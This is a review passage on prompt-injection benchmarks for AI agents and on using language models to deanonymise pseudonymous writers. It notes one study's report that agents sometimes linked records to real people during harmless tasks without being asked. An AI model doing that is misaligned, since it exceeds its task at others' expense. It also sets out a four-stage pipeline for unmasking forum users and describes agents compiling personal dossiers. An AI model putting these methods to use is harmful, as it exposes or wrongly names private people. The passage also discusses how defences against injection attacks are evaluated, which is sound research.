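AgentDojo's developers designed the benchmark so that others could add new attacks, and they warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack. Many researchers still run the attacks that came with it. Even *SecOPD*, which is about attackers who adapt, used the standard planted message for its AgentDojo tests.

A defence can do well on such a test by recognising the familiar wording. Ma and colleagues examined ten defences on five models and found that fixed benchmarks often greatly overestimate how well defences protect. Defences with good reported results have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapted to them. Ma and colleagues also cite AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, as evidence that simpler tasks understate how often defences obstruct legitimate work. Even on AgentDojo, one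 filter cut DeepSeek-v4-Pro's usefulness from 89.5% to 54.4%.

Fixed tests are still worth running. All 629 security cases cost about $35 to run on GPT-4o in 2024, so a developer can repeat them after every update. Fixed tests also use the same attacks on every system, whereas an adaptive attack is tailored to one defence. The benchmark group at the Dagstuhl seminar, whose report Günnemann and colleagues edited, acknowledged that this tailoring makes defences very hard to compare. A fixed test shows the least an attacker can achieve, so Grok 4.20's 33% is good evidence of a weakness, but a score near zero is poor evidence of safety.

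### Proposals for better tests

The seminar group, which included AgentDojo's co-author Marc Fischer, wants benchmarks with changing content and a stable framework to which researchers can add any attack or defence. It recommends running several adaptive attacks, each more than once. To keep the testing manageable, it suggests finding a small set of informative cases. In an informal check, the group found that many cases in existing benchmarks succeed or fail together, so running all of them adds little information.

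The group also wants researchers to measure an attacker's budget in money, time and how visible the planted text may be. A success rate is hard to interpret without a budget. In CAISI's tests, for example, the rate rose from 57% to 80% over 25 tries. But the group warns against using budgets to restrict tests artificially, since real attackers may have larger budgets than researchers expect.

Gray Swan's organisers plan to update their results every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. This keeps the attacks from becoming outdated, but human contests are expensive and hard to repeat exactly. The few skilled participants who find most of the attacks may also change from one contest to the next.

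Automated testing is easier to repeat. In *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, Hofer, Fischer and Baader describe a system at the security company Snyk that runs models as agents in changing environments against adaptive attackers and gives each model a risk score from 0 to 1,000. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 83 and GPT-5.5 scored 92, making Terra slightly safer on this measure. On the IPI benchmark a month earlier, attackers had succeeded against Terra in 30.4% of cases and against GPT-5.5 in 20.8%. The tests may cover different risks, but they rank the two models in opposite order, so a company's choice between them would depend on which test it used.

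## Using language models to identify anonymous writers

An agent with web search can infer facts about an anonymous forum member from their posts, then look for a person who fits those facts. The model does not need to have memorised anything about that person, because the revealing text is in the prompt. Methods that limit memorisation, such as the Goldfish loss and differential privacy, therefore offer no protection against this.

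### Guessing personal details from posts

Staab, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured the first half of this process in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They give the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

The team collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, income, location and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. It cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took a 240th of the time. The researchers inferred the labels from the posts, so the score measures how closely GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader, who may sometimes have been wrong about the person.

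Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that deletes places, names, dates and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. It didn't fall further because local phrases and habits remained in the text.

### From clues to a name

Deanonymisation requires finding clues about somebody, such as that they are a nurse of about 40 in Melbourne, and then matching those clues to one person. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified people behind anonymous Netflix ratings by matching the ratings to public reviews on the film site IMDb. Their method needed data in neat tables, so it did not work on ordinary forum posts.

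Researchers at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme, adapted the idea to free text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divide the work into four stages:

1. *Extract.* A model summarises what a person's posts reveal about them, such as their job, city and hobbies.
2. *Search.* Software compares the summary with those of all the candidates and keeps the most similar ones.
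3. *Reason.* A model examines this shortlist and picks the likeliest match, or none.
4. *Calibrate.* Each match gets a confidence score, and the attacker discards those below a threshold.

To score such an attack, researchers need to know the right answers, which is difficult when the targets are anonymous. Lermen and colleagues worked around this in two ways. Some users of the technology forum Hacker News link to their LinkedIn page, so the team removed the link and other direct identifiers, then tried to match the users to their LinkedIn pages. For Reddit, they split one person's history into two artificial accounts and tried to match them.

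Recall is the share of findable people whom the attack identifies correctly, and precision is the share of its identifications that are correct. Raising the confidence threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. The older method in the table is adapted from the Netflix attack.

| Task | People to match | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
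|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn page to Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film fans, split by community | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users, split by time | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The study's abstract reports a best result of up to 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with almost zero for older methods. This comparison is slightly unfair to the older method, which used only the list of Reddit communities each person had posted in, while the models could use the comments themselves. The film test is fairer because both methods used the same extracted titles, ratings and dates. The models still did better, but they identified far fewer people than in the first comparison.

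Lermen and colleagues also tested an agent that searched the open web for a person's real name, at $1 to $4 per profile. It identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest. It did worse on two small Reddit groups, getting 13 right and 5 wrong among 25 academics, and 9 right and 1 wrong among 36 people discussing their careers.

### People wrongly named

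At 90% precision, one identification in ten is wrong. In the test that split Reddit users by time, recall at that precision was 67.3%, which means about 3,365 correct matches and 374 false ones. At 99% precision, the attacker would make about 1,920 correct matches and 19 false ones.

Running the web-searching agent on all 89,000 active Hacker News users in the study's candidate pool would cost between $89,000 and $356,000. At the rates in the test, it would name the wrong person about 6,600 times. An employer or a secret police force might act on those names without checking them, and the people named might never learn why they were targeted.

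These figures assume that every target has a match to find. Most people on a list may have no second account at all, and any name the attack produces for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues account for this with a formula:

precision = (π × R) / (π × R + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match. Among those targets, R is the share the attack identifies correctly (its recall) and W is the share it misidentifies. F is the share of targets without a match for whom it names anybody. Suppose a hypothetical attack has an R of 50% and a W and F of 5% each. If all of its 10,000 targets have a match, it makes 5,000 correct identifications and 500 wrong ones, a precision of 91%. If only 1,000 have a match, it makes 500 of each, and precision drops to 50%.

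An attacker can respond by demanding more confidence. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one target in 10,000 has a match, a version of their attack would still find 9% of the findable people at 90% precision. This is much less certain than it looks, because it requires F to be no more than about one in a million and the team tested only about 5,000 targets without a match. A single false identification among them would have cut precision to about 4%. The result therefore depends on there having been none, and even that would not rule out an F as high as about 0.06%, which would reduce precision to only about 1.5%.

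### How much protection is left

Practical obscurity is a legal term for the protection people have when information about them is available but takes too much effort to find. The study concludes that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users, and that "pseudonymity does not provide meaningful protection online".

The evidence for this broad claim comes from people who were probably easier to identify than most. Somebody who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide, and may mention employers and projects that a careful person would leave out. The team removed the links but kept details such as institutions and colleagues' names. The split Reddit accounts avoid this problem, but two halves of one account are more alike, and so easier to match, than a main account and a secret one.

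Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both biases. They argue that their recall figures may be too high but that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary users. Even if it does, lower recall would reduce precision. If the web-searching agent had found only a tenth as many Hacker News users and made the same 25 mistakes, fewer than half of its identifications would have been correct.

The amount of text also matters a great deal. Among the film fans, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people whose two sets of posts had only one film in common, who made up nearly half the group, and 48.1% for those with ten or more in common. The strong result for Reddit users split by time came from people with at least 100 comments in each half.

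Larger candidate pools reduced recall more slowly. In the LinkedIn test, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, and the team projects about 45% with a million. The researchers warn that this projection extends a straight line well beyond the data.

The study makes a good case that the cost of identifying people no longer protects those who have posted a lot about themselves under one name. Its results suggest that pseudonymity still worked fairly well against these methods in early 2026 for people who had posted only a few impersonal comments.

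### When the model already knows the writer

Later models can sometimes name a writer without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public. The model also gave the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those by very active users.

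Identifying reviewers from their reviews blurs the distinction between inference and leakage. The model could not have memorised the reviews, but it had probably been trained on the reviewers' published papers and could recognise how they write and what they care about. Accuracy depended heavily on this familiarity. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly attributed 92% of stories by writers it rated as well known to it, but none of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it.

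The finding also weakens an argument in the February study. Lermen and colleagues suspected that their models had been trained on Hacker News and Reddit, but thought memorisation could not explain the results, partly because more reasoning improved them. In the LinkedIn test, more reasoning raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%. But Desai and colleagues found that reasoning also helps a model remember people who are barely familiar to it. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, maximum reasoning effort raised accuracy from 8% to 38%. The February results may therefore depend more on memorisation than Lermen and colleagues thought.

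Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents can match records well even with tabular data. Using very few ratings per person from the Netflix data, agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. In other tests, agents sometimes linked records to individuals while doing a harmless task, without anyone asking them to.

### Testing on real people

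A realistic test of deanonymisation can expose the people it is run on, so Lermen and colleagues did not try to identify any truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit users. ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study. The team published no names and withheld its code, its processed data and the details of the web-searching agent. This makes the results hard to replicate, but the data consists of real people's profiles, and the code could be used to identify other people.

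Lermen and colleagues made one exception. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and Tianshi Li had already reported identifying 6 of 24. Lermen's team ran its agent on 33 who discussed past research and judged that it identified 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, but could not fully verify this without the scientists' help. The team justifies the test by pointing out that Li had already carried out a similar attack. That is a weak reason to identify more people whose transcripts had been redacted for their privacy, although the test does show that the risk was real for people who had never linked their accounts.

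Among Desai and colleagues, only Hal Daumé III, who had been a programme co-chair of the conference, had access to the private reviews. He ran all the experiments on them himself.

Asking for consent solves more of the problem. Three of the February researchers did this in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, December 2026), which studied how much an agent can find out about a given person. Agents answered intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and locations, and matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. The agents also wrote dossiers, which volunteers could check against facts nobody else knew. In one case the agent worked out a home address from a family's email domain, and in another it exposed an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships.

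About 140 people took part and 89 read their dossiers, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. These readers rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. People with a lot to hide may be less likely to volunteer, so such a dossier could pose a greater risk to the average person than these figures suggest.

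### Defences

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports. These measures would make it harder to attack a whole site, but would do little to protect a single target whose posts are public. They would also not affect copies that people have already made, such as the public archives of old comments used in the Reddit tests.

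Companies that provide models could monitor for deanonymisation or train their models to refuse it. The researchers are pessimistic about both because each stage of deanonymisation looks like ordinary work, such as summarising a profile or ranking search results. In 2023 Staab and colleagues found that models from four companies refused between 0% and 10.7% of requests to infer personal details, and Desai and colleagues report that refusals are still rare.

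Organisations can edit text before releasing it. Removing explicit identifiers is the standard practice for large datasets, as *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes, but it leaves the contextual clues that these attacks use. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) uses a model to rewrite those clues as well. Its method led to fewer identifications than any other method tested, except those with differential privacy, and kept 72% to 76% of the text's usefulness. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), however, several rewriting tools made a negligible difference when researchers tried to link anonymous chatbot prompts to their writers.

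Individual users have few good options. Deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them, and Desai and colleagues found that AI paraphrasing only partly hides a text's author, because the content still gives clues. Posting less under each name and using different names for different subjects should help, judging by the film test, where people became much easier to match as their two sets of posts overlapped more. But someone who joins a forum to discuss an illness or a bad employer has to share some details for the discussion to be useful.
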